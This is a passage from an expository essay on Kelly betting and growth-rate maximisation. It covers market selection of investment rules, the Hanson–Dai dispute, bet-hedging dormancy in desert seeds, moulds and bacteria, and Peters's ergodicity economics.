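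Σ r_k ln(r_k/p_k).

This is the relative entropy between the rule and the prices, which is positive unless the two are the same. The investor therefore expects to gain on the market, in log terms, whenever they differ. Since nobody can own more than the whole market, these gains cannot continue forever, and the investor's share settles at a positive level. Evstigneev and colleagues proved a corresponding inequality for assets that investors can resell. They also showed that prices cannot stay at the rule's proportions while investors with other fixed rules keep part of the wealth, so those investors' share shrinks towards zero.

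The generalised Kelly rule differs from maximising expected log wealth at current prices. Suppose the orchard and vineyard claims expire after one toss and each makes up half of the market's price. An investor who puts a fraction a of wealth into the orchard has a multiplier of 0.5 + a after heads and 1.5 − a after tails. Expected log wealth is highest at a = 0.7, where the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, the same as from staking the Kelly fraction of 20% at even money. The generalised Kelly investor puts only 55% into the orchard and gets multipliers of 1.05 and 0.95, the same as from staking 5%. His wealth share grows by 0.9% a round, compared with 2.0% for the log maximiser.

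The two strategies agree only when the orchard makes up 55% of the market's price. For assets that pay once, *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices* (Zhitlukhin, 2021) shows that an investor can find a surviving strategy by supposing that his own choices determine all prices and maximising expected log wealth at those prices. The paper proves that this strategy survives whatever the other investors do, and that any other surviving strategy must eventually become close to it. A log maximiser can also survive, because his allocation to the orchard moves towards 55% as its share of the market's price does. The theorem about fixed rules does not show that the generalised Kelly investor would drive him out.

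When an asset's prospects change over time, investing a fixed proportion of wealth in it is no longer enough to maximise growth. *Optimal growth strategies for a representative agent in a continuous-time asset market* (Zhitlukhin, 2022) showed that if most investors divide their wealth among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of future dividends, giving nearer dividends more weight, no small investor can expect to grow their wealth faster.

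All these results assume that everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth. Evstigneev and colleagues impose this to compare portfolios fairly, since a good portfolio might otherwise seem to perform badly only because its owner spends more. The theorem therefore identifies the portfolio that wins among investors who save the same fraction of their wealth, and an investor who holds it can still lose to someone who saves more.

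### Different beliefs that coexist

The generalised Kelly rule also requires correct expectations about payouts. In *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016) found that when everyone follows the rule but nobody has the right beliefs, investors with different beliefs often survive together. Small changes to those beliefs do not alter this.

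The short-lived orchard and vineyard claims show how this can happen. One investor thinks heads has a 50% chance and puts half her wealth into the orchard. The other thinks it has a 75% chance and puts in 62.5% of his. The true chance is 60%, so the first investor is more accurate, and in a market for heads and tails claims she would end up with all the wealth. But here, if she owns nearly all the wealth, his share grows by about 1.7% a round, and if he owns nearly all of it, hers grows by about 3.2%. Both therefore survive, and prices keep moving as wealth shifts between them.

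Bottazzi and colleagues explain this with "effective beliefs", the beliefs that would lead a log maximiser to choose the same portfolio at current prices. When the first investor sets the prices, the second bets as if heads had a 56% chance, which is closer to the truth than either investor's real belief. When the second investor sets the prices, the first bets as if the chance were 70%, which is closer to the truth than the second's real belief of 75%. Because they ignore prices, both investors bet less aggressively than their beliefs would justify, as fractional Kelly bettors do, and this partly corrects their mistakes. If both maximised expected log wealth at current prices, the second investor's share of wealth would shrink towards zero.

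Investors typically coexist when the truth lies between their beliefs. Bottazzi and colleagues found this over large ranges of beliefs, whether or not investors could trade every risk. Adding new assets to a market sometimes made coexistence more likely and sometimes less.

### Hanson's forecast

Robin Hanson forecasts that near-Kelly funds will eventually dominate financial prices, but he thinks they are far from doing so now. His evidence in *Dreamtime Finance* comes from the economist John Cochrane, who reports that when share prices rise relative to dividends, lower returns tend to follow, rather than higher dividends. Hanson takes this as a sign that prices in general swing for no good reason. Cochrane attributes the swings to changes in the return investors demand, not to markets being slow to absorb information.

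Hanson concludes that the main barrier is funds' ability and willingness to reinvest most of what they earn, rather than the portfolio rule. He repeats a claim that successful investors such as Warren Buffett and Bill Gross already use Kelly methods. He suggests that many people would gladly set up trusts that grew for centuries after their deaths and then paid distant descendants to remember them, but many such arrangements are not legally enforceable. He doubts that this barrier will last in a large, decentralised world.

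The models support Hanson's emphasis on reinvestment. He wonders how long funds of this kind would need to take over, and a rough estimate depends on how much they save. Suppose they start with 0.1% of all wealth and spend almost nothing, while everyone else spends 3% of their wealth a year. If all portfolios perform equally well, the funds own half of all wealth after about 230 years. If instead the funds spend at the same rate as everyone else, and a better portfolio gains them an extra 0.2% a year, they need about 3,500 years. Thrifty funds could therefore take over long before selection had improved portfolios much, and their own portfolios might be mediocre.

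Hanson also predicts that interest rates will fall and that great booms and busts will end. Evstigneev and colleagues say that their theory predicts relative asset prices and cannot be used to judge the overall level of the market. In their model, total wealth equals current dividends divided by the fraction of wealth that people spend. If that fraction falls from 5% to 1%, wealth rises from 20 to 100 times current dividends, and assets yield much less. If the fraction stays constant, total wealth moves only with dividends. Both of Hanson's predictions could therefore come true if steady, patient savers owned most of the wealth, whether or not they followed a Kelly rule.

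The rule itself should matter for relative prices, but there the funds would need to know the distant future. Two funds may both follow the generalised Kelly rule even if one expects land to make up 30% of the world's wealth and the other expects 20%. If the true share lies between these estimates, neither fund will necessarily drive the other out, and the price of land could keep shifting as wealth passes back and forth between them.

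## When does natural selection favour the highest growth rate?

Annual plants are an easier case than funds, which can outgrow their rivals just by spending less. The plants reinvest everything, since each year's seeds are the whole stake for the next. If each seed of some type leaves R₁ seeds on average in the first year, R₂ in the second and so on, one seed becomes R₁ × R₂ × … × R_T seeds after T years. The environment is therefore multiplicative, and the type's long-run growth factor is the geometric mean of its yearly factors, which biologists call geometric mean fitness. The logarithm of this mean is the growth rate g.

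Two types of plant that share a field and its weather are like two gamblers betting on the same coin tosses, so if both are numerous, the type with the higher geometric mean fitness will almost certainly outnumber the other eventually. Crowding doesn't change this as long as it thins both types in the same proportion.

Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, spell out the analogy with gambling. An individual corresponds to a unit of money, the state of the environment to the result of a race, and the number of offspring to the odds. The bets are the proportions in which members of the lineage adopt different ways of living. The main limitation of the analogy is that no gambler chooses the bets, since each cell or seed responds only to what it can sense. A lineage can still divide its stake, because if every seed inherits the same 56% chance of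 germinating, about 56% of a large crop will germinate.

### Cohen's seeds

In 1966 the ecologist Dan Cohen used this reasoning to explain why some seeds of desert plants stay dormant in the soil when they could germinate. In a simple version of his model, a fraction f of the seeds germinates each year. Each of these yields Y new seeds in a good year, which has probability p, and none in a bad year. A dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s. The growth rate is

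g(f) = p ln[fY + (1 − f)s] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − f)s].

Its derivative is zero where

p(Y − s)/[s + f(Y − s)] = (1 − p)/(1 − f),

which rearranges to

f = (pY − s)/(Y − s).

This holds if pY is greater than s. Otherwise it is best for every seed to stay dormant. With p = 0.6, Y = 10 and s = 0.9, the best fraction is 5.1/9.1, or 56%.

This is a Kelly bet in which dormant seeds correspond to money not staked. A germinating seed gives up a 90% chance of surviving for a 60% chance of producing ten seeds, equivalent to odds of about 10.1 to 1. The general formula for the Kelly fraction again gives 56%.

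| Share of seeds that germinates | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Geometric mean | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 3.63 | 0.63 | 1.80 | 2.43 |
| 56% | 6.00 | 0.40 | 2.02 | 3.76 |
| 90% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 1.43 | 5.49 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.00 |

A lineage that germinates 90% of its seeds has higher average reproductive success than one that germinates 56%, but after 20 years with the typical 12 good ones, the 56% lineage is about 950 times as numerous. Biologists use the term bet-hedging for giving up some average reproductive success to reduce variation between good and bad years.

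Lacoste and colleagues give a similar model of bacteria. In each period, a growing cell divides in two if there is little antibiotic and dies if there is a lot, while a dormant cell survives either way. If there is a lot of antibiotic in 40% of periods, the lineage grows fastest with 20% of its cells growing, just as a bettor's wealth grows fastest with 20% of it staked on a 60% coin at even money.

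A lineage may inherit a germination fraction that suits the wrong climate. A fraction of 45% would be best if good years came half the time. If they come 60% of the time, this fraction lowers the lineage's growth by 0.0201 a year, exactly the growth a Kelly bettor loses per toss by making the same mistake about the coin. Steiner, Robson and Samuelson (2022), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, prove that the loss always equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those the lineage's behaviour suits, whatever the payoffs, provided the mistake is small enough that the lineage still uses all the same options.

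### Shared and independent risk

So far all the seeds have had the same weather. Now suppose the wind scatters them over a great many valleys, so that each seed draws its own good or bad year. About 60% of germinating seeds then succeed every year, and a large lineage multiplies by

6f + 0.9(1 − f)

with hardly any variation. This is highest when every seed germinates. A lineage that does so grows sixfold each year, and within ten years it outnumbers the lineage that germinates 56% by more than a hundred to one.

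An individual seed's chances are the same whether risk is independent or shared. When each carrier of a strategy faces independent risk, good and bad luck average out across the lineage within each year, so the typical outcome is the average and selection favours the strategy with the highest average growth. When all carriers share the same risk, luck can average out only over the years. Yearly growth factors multiply, so selection then favours the strategy with the highest expected log growth.

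Steiner and colleagues credit the economist Arthur Robson (1996) with introducing growth models that contain both shared and independent risk. The main finding of the research that followed is that evolution selects for a stronger aversion to shared risk than to independent risk. For example, if a gamble gives individuals two or four offspring with equal probability and the risk is shared, the type that accepts it grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.83, per generation. An independent gamble on 1.9 or 3.9 offspring, with the same odds, gives a factor of 2.9, so selection favours individuals who prefer it. Individuals who cared only about their own number of offspring would choose the first gamble, because both of its outcomes are larger.

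Most real risks combine independent and shared luck. Steiner and colleagues treat the two cases separately, but the same reasoning applies to a mixture if one averages over the independent luck within each year and then takes the expected logarithm over the shared luck. Suppose that in Cohen's model a few scattered places get rain even in a bad year, and germinating seeds there yield ten seeds as usual. If 2% of germinating seeds land in such places, the best fraction to germinate rises from 56% to 73%. If 4% do, it rises to 100%. A small amount of independent luck can therefore remove the reason for hedging, as long as the lineage is numerous and widely spread.

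Hedging also loses its value when random events are frequent and each changes the population size only slightly. Steiner and colleagues show that when periods are short enough, the same choice is best under both kinds of risk. Cohen's plants are far from this limit, because a single bad year kills every seed that germinated.

If seeds face risk independently and every seed germinates, each living seed descends only from ancestors that had good years, even though each ancestor had a 40% chance of a bad one. Steiner and colleagues point out that a biologist who estimated the odds from survivors would get them wrong. In this case, the biologist would conclude that bad years never happen.

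### Probability matching

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, used shared risk to explain probability matching. When people repeatedly guess whether a biased coin will land heads or tails, many of them guess heads about as often as it comes up. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, this makes them right 52% of the time, while always guessing heads would make them right 60% of the time. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates.

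In Brennan and Lo's model, each individual lives for one period and makes one choice, a or b. It inherits only a probability f of choosing a. In their main example, a gives three offspring in 60% of periods and none in the rest, while b gives three offspring exactly when a gives none. A type that always chooses a dies out the first time conditions turn against it. The growth rate is

0.6 ln(3f) + 0.4 ln[3(1 − f)],

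which is highest at f = 0.6, matching the probabilities as the gambler does in Kelly's horse race.

In a large population of matchers, an individual gives up no expected share of the next generation by choosing a only 60% of the time, although always choosing a would give it 1.8 offspring on average instead of 1.56. The average individual has 1.8 offspring when a succeeds and 1.2 when b does. Relative to that average, the expected success of choosing a is 0.6 × 3/1.8 and that of choosing b is 0.4 × 3/1.2, both of which equal one. Some biologists have nonetheless interpreted such behaviour as altruism.

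Exact matching depends on the wrong choice leaving no offspring. If it leaves one, the best probability of choosing a under the formula is 70%, and if it leaves two, everyone should choose a. Brennan and Lo suggest that such differences may explain why experiments find matching only some of the time.

The model shows that selection can produce randomising without learning or even a nervous system. It explains the coin-guessing experiments less well. People in those experiments make many guesses in one lifetime, and their gains add together. A wrong guess does not leave them without offspring, nor does it affect everyone with the same genes at once. Brennan and Lo would need a further argument that people apply a rule that evolved for shared, deadly risks to a task whose risks are neither shared nor deadly.

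### The dispute between Hanson and Dai

In an online exchange about Hanson's forecast, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why we should expect selection to favour maximising expected log returns. He argued that creatures that maximise their expected number of descendants have more descendants on average over all possible worlds. These descendants are concentrated in a few worlds with enormous populations, while creatures that maximise expected log descendants dominate in most worlds. Dai saw no reason to care more about dominating most worlds than about taking over the few that are "really worth taking over". Hanson agreed that the first kind of creature has the most expected descendants, but replied that we have little reason to expect to see such creatures selected.

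If risk is independent, Dai's creatures also win in practice, because the average is the typical outcome. The dispute is therefore about shared risk, where both men's arithmetic is correct. In Cohen's model, the lineage in which every seed germinates has the highest average after 20 years, but that average comes entirely from the one run in 27,000 without a bad year, and the lineage is extinct in every other run. Dai's maximiser is an extreme case of the bold investors that Eden and colleagues describe.

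Hanson's answer is the better prediction of which creatures exist. One reason is that the largest populations are impossible. In the run without a bad year, each founding seed would have 10²⁰ descendants, which at a milligram each would weigh a hundred billion tonnes. If there is room for only a billion seeds per founder, the lineage that germinates every seed averages at most about 37,000 after 20 years. The lineage that germinates 56% has at least 1.3 million in most runs, so with this limit its average is higher too.

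Dai also appealed to the self-indication assumption, under which we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the creatures in all possible worlds. This makes us more likely to find ourselves in a crowded world. But we can also look at the weather record. Which lineage is ahead depends only on how many good years have occurred. If their share is q, the best fraction was (qY − s)/(Y − s). The worlds Dai has in mind have had unusually few bad years. Anyone who finds the usual share of bad years in the record should expect the hedging lineage to be ahead, however many observers live in other worlds.

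### Pooling independent bets

A related objection is that Kelly betting loses its advantage when many people bet on separate events. If 1,000 gamblers start with a dollar each and stake everything, at even odds, on every toss of their own 60% coins, then after ten tosses about six of them will have around $6,200 between them and the rest will have nothing. A thousand Kelly bettors would have about $1,480 in total.

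This lead depends on having enough gamblers for the number of tosses. After 20 tosses, there is a 96% chance that none of the thousand has any money left. Plants avoid this problem because each successful seed leaves ten more, which succeed or fail independently, whereas a gambler who wins has more money but still only one coin to toss.

The gamblers can solve this by pooling their money and sharing the winnings after every toss. Two gamblers with separate coins should stake 38% of their joint wealth to make it grow fastest, and a thousand should stake nearly all of it. The thousand would then gain almost 20% a toss. Pooling lets them stake more than 20%, but the group is still staking its own Kelly fraction. In a market where people can trade every risk, they would similarly spread independent risks among themselves. They could not spread shared risks, such as a recession, so the case for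 Kelly betting remains for those risks.

### Finite horizons and extinction

The theorems about geometric mean fitness assume long periods and large populations, and critics have asked what happens when these assumptions don't hold. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, modelled a contest between two lineages in the same changing environment. A lineage wins if it is larger than the other after a set number of generations and has never fallen below an extinction threshold. Its starting size is random, which serves the same purpose as the preliminary gamble in Bell and Cover's contest.

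Tal and Tran proved that without an extinction threshold, the only strategy that is a best reply to itself is the one with the highest expected log growth. This holds for any number of generations, and also when the winner is the first lineage to reach a target size. In their simulations, the result still held at low thresholds, which rarely caused extinction. At higher thresholds, the strategy that was a best reply to itself sometimes differed from the growth-maximising one, and sometimes there were several such strategies or none. They also found that if one lineage uses some other strategy, the best reply to it varies and need not be the growth-maximising one. They therefore show that two growth-maximising lineages would be in equilibrium, but not that evolution must reach that equilibrium.

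*A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) makes a different criticism, based on the probability of extinction. It defines the best strategy as the one that minimises the chance of ending up below some small size after a long time. For a growing population, this means maximising the mean of log growth divided by its standard deviation. In an example based on cabbage butterflies, a female divides her eggs between a rich but dangerous habitat and a poor but safe one. Growth is fastest with 62% of the eggs in the dangerous habitat, but the ratio of mean to standard deviation is highest with 41%. By the same criterion, it is best not to bet at all on the 60% coin.

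The coin example shows why this measure cannot replace the growth rate as a guide to selection. A bettor who never bets can't go broke, but almost any sensible bettor will eventually become far richer. A lineage may likewise be very safe and still become a tiny part of the population.

In *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) tested the link between geometric-mean fitness and survival by simulating populations that began with 100 individuals and counting how many avoided extinction. Offspring numbers were random whole numbers, so a population could die out by bad luck even when its average growth factor was positive.

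| Held fixed | Varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth factor of 1.005, with a factor of 1.29 in one environment | How often that environment occurred | Survival and geometric mean fell together |
| Geometric mean of 0.95, with a factor of 0.8 in one environment | Growth factor in the other environment | Survival after 100 generations rose with the variation in growth |
| A safe habitat with a factor of 0.98 and a risky one with 0.7 or 1.2 | Share of offspring in the risky habitat | Dividing offspring gave the best survival, but the best share depended on the generation counted |
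| Good and bad years equally common | Specialists in good or bad years, and a hedger | The hedger survived best for 30 generations, but the bad-year specialist overtook it after 40 |
| Geometric mean of 0.775 | Growth factors of 0.8 and 0.75, 0.6 and 1.0, or 0.5 and 1.2 | After 15 generations, the most variable population survived best |

These results show that a higher geometric mean does not always bring a better chance of survival. But the reversals occurred in populations that were typically shrinking. Such a population can last only through unusual luck, so variation helps it, although it would endanger a growing population. In the comparison between the hedger and the specialists, numbers fell by about a fifth each generation, so at most about 1% of the populations can have survived to the fortieth. Okabe and colleagues acknowledge that the differences were extremely small. They did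 not study competition or populations with a geometric mean above one, which is where the Kelly argument makes its main prediction.

Small populations are a more serious difficulty. Okabe and colleagues cite Weissman and others (2025), who studied which of two types eventually takes over. In a population of about 100, the outcome predicted by geometric mean fitness could reverse when the types' geometric means differed by about 0.01. Even independent risk is a disadvantage when numbers are small. Okabe and Yoshimura describe a result by John Gillespie, who subtracted from each type's average offspring number the variance divided by the population size. The type with the higher result has the better chance of taking over. If the variance is one, the deduction is 0.01 in a population of 100 and 0.0001 in a population of 10,000.

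### From offspring to money

Selection on offspring does not by itself produce log utility for money; that also depends on how money turns into offspring. Brennan and Lo consider geometric mean fitness much better founded in biology than in finance, where they accept Paul Samuelson's objection to it.

Suppose people settle a bet before having children and do not pass on their wealth. Let someone with final wealth w have c × w^k children on average, for some constants c and k. If the outcome of the bet is shared by everyone with the same inherited attitude to risk, selection favours the attitude that maximises

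E[ln(c w^k)] = ln c + k E[ln w].

Suppose a person's number of children is proportional to w^k, where w is wealth and k is positive. If everyone shares the same outcome, selection favours log utility for money, whatever the value of k. If each person draws their own outcome, selection favours the highest expected value of w^k, which for k below one is power utility with γ = 1 − k. For instance, if four times the wealth brings twice the children, k is a half, and the favoured stake on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning is 38.5% of wealth. If children are proportional to wealth, selection favours staking everything.

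The result depends on how wealth affects the number of children people have. If that number stops rising above some level of wealth, further wealth has no reproductive value, so log utility cannot hold at every level of wealth. The argument also requires that attitudes to risk are inherited and that bets affect the number of children over many generations.

In the market argument, selection acts on investments, and Hanson pointed out to Dai that it can reward the Kelly rule even if wealth has no effect on anybody's descendants. But even strong selection on the number of offspring wouldn't necessarily produce Kelly bettors in a casino. One gambler's luck is independent of another's, so selection would favour the Kelly fraction only if people inherited a single attitude to all risks and most of the important risks, such as famine, affected everyone together.

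## Do plants and microbes hedge their bets as the theory predicts?

Seeds in one field face the same drought, and bacteria in one patient face the same antibiotic. Because they share risks far more than gamblers in a casino do, selection should favour lineages with the highest expected log growth. If these lineages divide between growth and dormancy in the proportions that maximise expected log growth, they have evolved something very like Kelly betting.

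Finding some dormant seeds is not enough to show this. In 2011 the biologist Andrew Simons proposed six grades of evidence for bet-hedging. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of how fruit flies respond to light, lists them from weakest to strongest:

1. The organism has a trait that could be a hedge.
2. The conditions that matter for the trait vary measurably.
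3. The variability has a genetic basis.
4. The variation affects survival or reproduction.
5. In experiments, hedging raises geometric mean fitness when conditions fluctuate.
6. The amount of hedging matches the predicted best amount.

The fly researchers claim only the first three. Light and temperature fluctuate more in Finland than in Kenya, and fly strains from the two countries still differ in variability in the laboratory. The idea that a fly's preference for light affects its number of offspring is still speculative. Sometimes even the link between environment and variability is missing, as *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability* reports for annual killifishes.

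The most important test for the Kelly argument is whether the amount of dormancy matches the prediction. In the example from Cohen's model, a lineage grows fastest when 56% of its seeds germinate. A lineage with 90% germination also keeps some seeds dormant, but it grows far more slowly. Many theories predict some dormancy, but few would predict 56% germination, so finding that figure would be much harder to put down to coincidence.

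But selection is weak near the best fraction, so we should not expect a perfect match. In the same example, a lineage that germinates 56% of its seeds needs about 870 years to reach a 95% chance of having outgrown one that germinates 50%.

### Bread mould with good and bad years

*Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (Graham, Smith and Simons, 2014) tested Cohen's model on a bread mould whose spores can stay dormant. The dormant fraction evolved under five regimes, which differed in how often unpredictable bad years occurred. If selection favoured the highest average success, no spores should have stayed dormant in regimes where bad years came less than half the time. If it favoured the highest geometric mean, dormancy should have evolved in proportion to the frequency of bad years.

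We can see where the proportion comes from by rearranging Cohen's formula. In the notation of the previous section, where p is the probability of a good year, the best share to keep dormant is

1 − f = (1 − p) × Y/(Y − s).

The second factor does not depend on how often bad years occur. The table applies the formula to the seeds and bacteria from the earlier examples.

| Frequency of bad years | Best dormant share, seeds | Best dormant share, bacteria |
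|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 20% | 22% | 40% |
| 30% | 33% | 60% |
| 40% | 44% | 80% |

Graham and colleagues followed 88 independently evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages. The final dormant fraction was proportional to the frequency of bad years, and it rose in some samples and fell in others, depending on where it had started. The falls are important because if laboratory life favoured more dormancy for some unrelated reason, the fraction would have been pushed upwards in every sample.

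This proportionality is stronger evidence than a mere tendency for dormancy to rise with risk. But it doesn't alone establish that the mould reached the best dormant fraction, because lineages with half the best fraction under every regime would show it too. The experimenters also imposed the bad years themselves, so their result shows that selection can adjust a hedge to the odds, but not how often natural conditions allow this.

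### Random switching in microbes

The mould already had dormant spores when the experiment began, but Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) showed in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging* that hedging can also evolve from scratch. They kept bacteria in an environment that continually favoured new forms, and mutation and selection produced one new form after another. In two of the 12 replicates, this sequence ended when a type evolved that switched rapidly and at random between forms, so its descendants already included the form favoured next.

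Hedging appeared in only two out of 12 cases, which is weak support for the claim that it is inevitable. The experiment is also little help in working out the right amount of hedging, because the bacteria did well whenever they produced something new. They didn't have to weigh one outcome against another, as a bettor on the 60% coin has to weigh heads against tails.

Bacteria that survive antibiotics without being genetically resistant look more like Kelly bettors. Lacoste and colleagues describe how a small fraction of cells is dormant before the drug arrives and survives it. When the survivors grow again, roughly the same fraction of their descendants is dormant. In their simple model, the best dormant fraction is twice the frequency of antibiotic periods, so it would be 2% for bacteria that meet antibiotics 1% of the time.

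To test this prediction, we would need to know how often the bacteria's ancestors were exposed to antibiotics. Inferring that frequency from the dormant fraction would be circular, because any fraction would then look optimal. The fraction may also depend on current conditions, since some populations contain more dormant cells when nutrients are scarce.

Microbes make it easier to rule out genetic differences. If half the individuals in a population carry genes for one form and half for another, the population is diverse but no lineage is hedging. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* therefore calls for evidence from genetically identical cells whose lineages can switch back and forth between forms. *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports such switching between mobile and non-mobile cells. But Tal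 and Tran warn that genetically identical cells can also differ because they specialise in different tasks, or because gene expression is noisy, even when the environment never changes.

Hedging also works only if the protected type survives until it is needed. Suppose that heat tolerance reduces yeast's growth by 10% each generation. If heat shocks come every eight generations, the ratio of tolerant cells to other cells falls to 43% of its starting value between shocks. If they come every 50 generations, the ratio falls to about 0.5% of its starting value, and a small population might lose its tolerant cells altogether.

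In *Avoiding dead ends* (2026), Raghu, Smith and Simons tested whether evolution can protect a hedge against such losses. They exposed eight lines of yeast to heat shocks about every eight generations, and then about every 50. They took lines from the end of each stage and grew them without shocks for 150 generations to see whether they lost their tolerance. The researchers had predicted that lines with a history of rare shocks would keep their tolerance better, and they report that this happened. The experiment measured tolerance as survival at 54 °C, so it does not test whether the yeast hedged by the best amount. If hedges do become hard to lose, though, a lineage may go on hedging too much long after its environment has become safer.

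### Desert annuals

The longest-running field study follows winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert, whose seeds can remain in the soil for more than a year before germinating. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarises Lawrence Venable's 2007 comparison of species, which used 21 years of records from Tumamoc Hill in Arizona. Rainfall affects some species' reproduction more than others', and the species whose reproduction varied most from year to year had the lowest germination fractions, as the theory predicts.

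This match is only in direction, and the species differ in many ways besides their sensitivity to rain. In 2014 Jennifer Gremer and Venable therefore used the demographic records to calculate the best germination fraction for each of 12 species. Their predictions closely matched the observed fractions only when the model allowed for crowding.

Crowding can considerably change the best fraction of seeds to germinate. Suppose a field produces the same total number of new seeds in every good year, however many seeds germinate. After several good years, the soil is full of seeds, and each seedling shares the field with many others. After several bad years, few seeds remain, and they do very well if they germinate in a good year, which raises the value of waiting.

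In this model, no rival fraction can displace the residents if their germination fraction is

f = p × (average share of new seeds in the soil after a good year).

When 60% of years are good and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, new seeds make up 54% of the total after a good year, and the germination fraction f is about 32%. With a fixed yield of ten seeds per seedling, f was 56%. A researcher who took yields from uncrowded plants could therefore conclude that a well-adapted species was far too cautious.

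Gremer and Venable's result is the best field evidence that organisms come near the growth-maximising fraction, but the prediction succeeds only in the model that includes crowding. There are good biological reasons to choose that model, though the evidence would be stronger if the prediction succeeded in both models.

Simons has studied a different kind of hedge in *Lobelia inflata*, whose seeds germinate at different times. *Fluctuating natural selection accounts for the evolution of diversification bet hedging* (Simons, 2009) attributes this spread to selection that changes direction unpredictably. The plant fertilises itself, so seeds from one parent are genetically very similar, and genetic differences are less likely to explain the variation among them than in most plants.

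### A plant that waits too long

The clearest evidence against a close match comes from *Clarkia xantiana*, a winter annual. In *Bet hedging is not sufficient to explain intraspecific variation in germination patterns*, Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues (2022) combined 15 years of monitoring in 20 populations with three years of field germination experiments, and calculated the germination fraction that would maximise each population's long-run growth.

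The calculated optimal germination fractions, which correspond to Kelly fractions, were two to five times higher than the observed ones. Delaying germination raised long-term fitness in only seven of the 20 populations, and populations facing greater risks did not germinate less.

Slow selection is unlikely to explain such a large gap. With the numbers from Cohen's model, a lineage that germinates at half the best fraction halves in size relative to the best lineage about every five years. At a fifth of the best fraction, it loses a third of its relative size every year. Either something keeps *Clarkia* from adapting, or the calculation leaves out something that makes delaying germination worthwhile.

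Crowding is one possible explanation for the gap, because the model of Siegmund and colleagues ignores it. Gremer and Venable's model had also failed without it. But the *Clarkia* yields came from plants growing in natural populations, so they already reflect some crowding, and it is unclear how much of the gap would close if the model accounted for crowding more fully.

Fifteen years may also be too short to measure the risk. A disaster that strikes one year in 20 has a 46% chance of not occurring during a 15-year study. Researchers who miss it will overestimate the best germination fraction, and the error here is in that direction. One missed disaster could affect the calculations for many populations at once, so having 20 of them would not solve the problem.

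### Other reasons to wait

Seeds may also wait because they can tell that the year will be bad. If the seeds in Cohen's example could predict the weather perfectly, all of them would germinate in good years and none in bad ones. Average germination would be 60%, almost the same as the 56% that is best for seeds with no information, so an observer who recorded only the average could mistake these seeds for hedgers. Their numbers would typically grow 3.8-fold a year, however, while those of the hedgers would double.

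Telling hedging apart from "predictive germination" requires comparing germination from year to year. Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within‐and among‐year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, distinguish the two and also consider combinations of them. They examined when seeds germinate within a season and how many wait for another year. A combination would still fit the Kelly argument, since a bettor with a partly reliable tip should adjust the stake to the tip and still hold some money back.

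Competition among siblings is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it may favour delayed germination even if the weather never varies. When a plant's seeds fall close together, the seedlings compete for the same light and water, so the parent may leave more descendants if some of the seeds germinate later. Metz, Klinkhamer and de Jong (2009), in *A different model to explain delayed germination*, also looked for an explanation that would work in stable environments.

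In the crowding model above, seeds mix throughout the field, so selection would favour the germination of every seed if every year were good. Crowding in that model changes the size of the hedge against bad years, whereas competition among siblings can favour waiting even without bad years. If sibling competition matters in *Clarkia*, seeds could wait longer than the weather justifies, and their germination need not follow differences in risk between populations.

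## Do people change their attitude to risk when stakes compound?

Unlike a lineage of annual plants, for which stakes always compound, a person can face both compounding bets and bets for fixed sums, so an experimenter can compare the same person's behaviour in both environments. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, and his colleagues have a theory called ergodicity economics, which holds that people act to make their own wealth grow as fast as possible over time. It predicts that people will behave as if they had log utility when bets compound (a multiplicative environment), which leads to Kelly betting, and as if they had linear utility when bets are for fixed sums (an additive environment), so that every extra dollar is worth the same to them.

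### A coin that adds 50% or takes 40%

Peters's best-known example is a fair coin that adds 50% to a bettor's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average over possibilities is a gain of 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. The time average, which is what one bettor gets per round over a long run, is a loss of about 5%. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.95 a round. For a bettor who starts with $100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150 and typical wealth is 52 cents.

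This bettor has all of their wealth at risk on every toss. If they can stake a fraction f instead, the growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f),

which is highest at f = 0.25. Staking a quarter of current wealth typically turns $100 into $186 after 100 rounds. Staking half gives no growth at all. The bettor with everything at risk is staking four times the Kelly fraction.

Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, describes an additive version of the coin flip, in which heads always adds $50 and tails always takes $40. The average gain across the possible outcomes is $5 a flip, and so is the average gain per flip over a long run. Physicists call a quantity ergodic if these two averages agree. The change in wealth is ergodic in the additive version but not in the multiplicative one.

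### Which quantity to average

Peters's method is to find a function of wealth whose change per round has the same distribution however rich the bettor is, and then maximise the expected change in that function. For the additive coin, the function is wealth itself, which always changes by +50 or −40. For the multiplicative coin, it is the logarithm of wealth, which always changes by +0.405 or −0.511.

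Ergodicity alone does not single out the logarithm. The percentage change in wealth also has the same distribution in every round, and its average over time settles at +5%, which is also its average over possible outcomes. But a bettor who maximised that average would stake everything and typically lose nearly all of it. Unlike percentage changes, changes in the logarithm add up over repeated bets, as Kelly pointed out. A 50% gain followed by a 40% loss leaves the bettor 10% poorer, not 10% richer. In a multiplicative environment, the logarithm and its rescaled versions are the only functions of wealth whose changes are ergodic and add up in this way.

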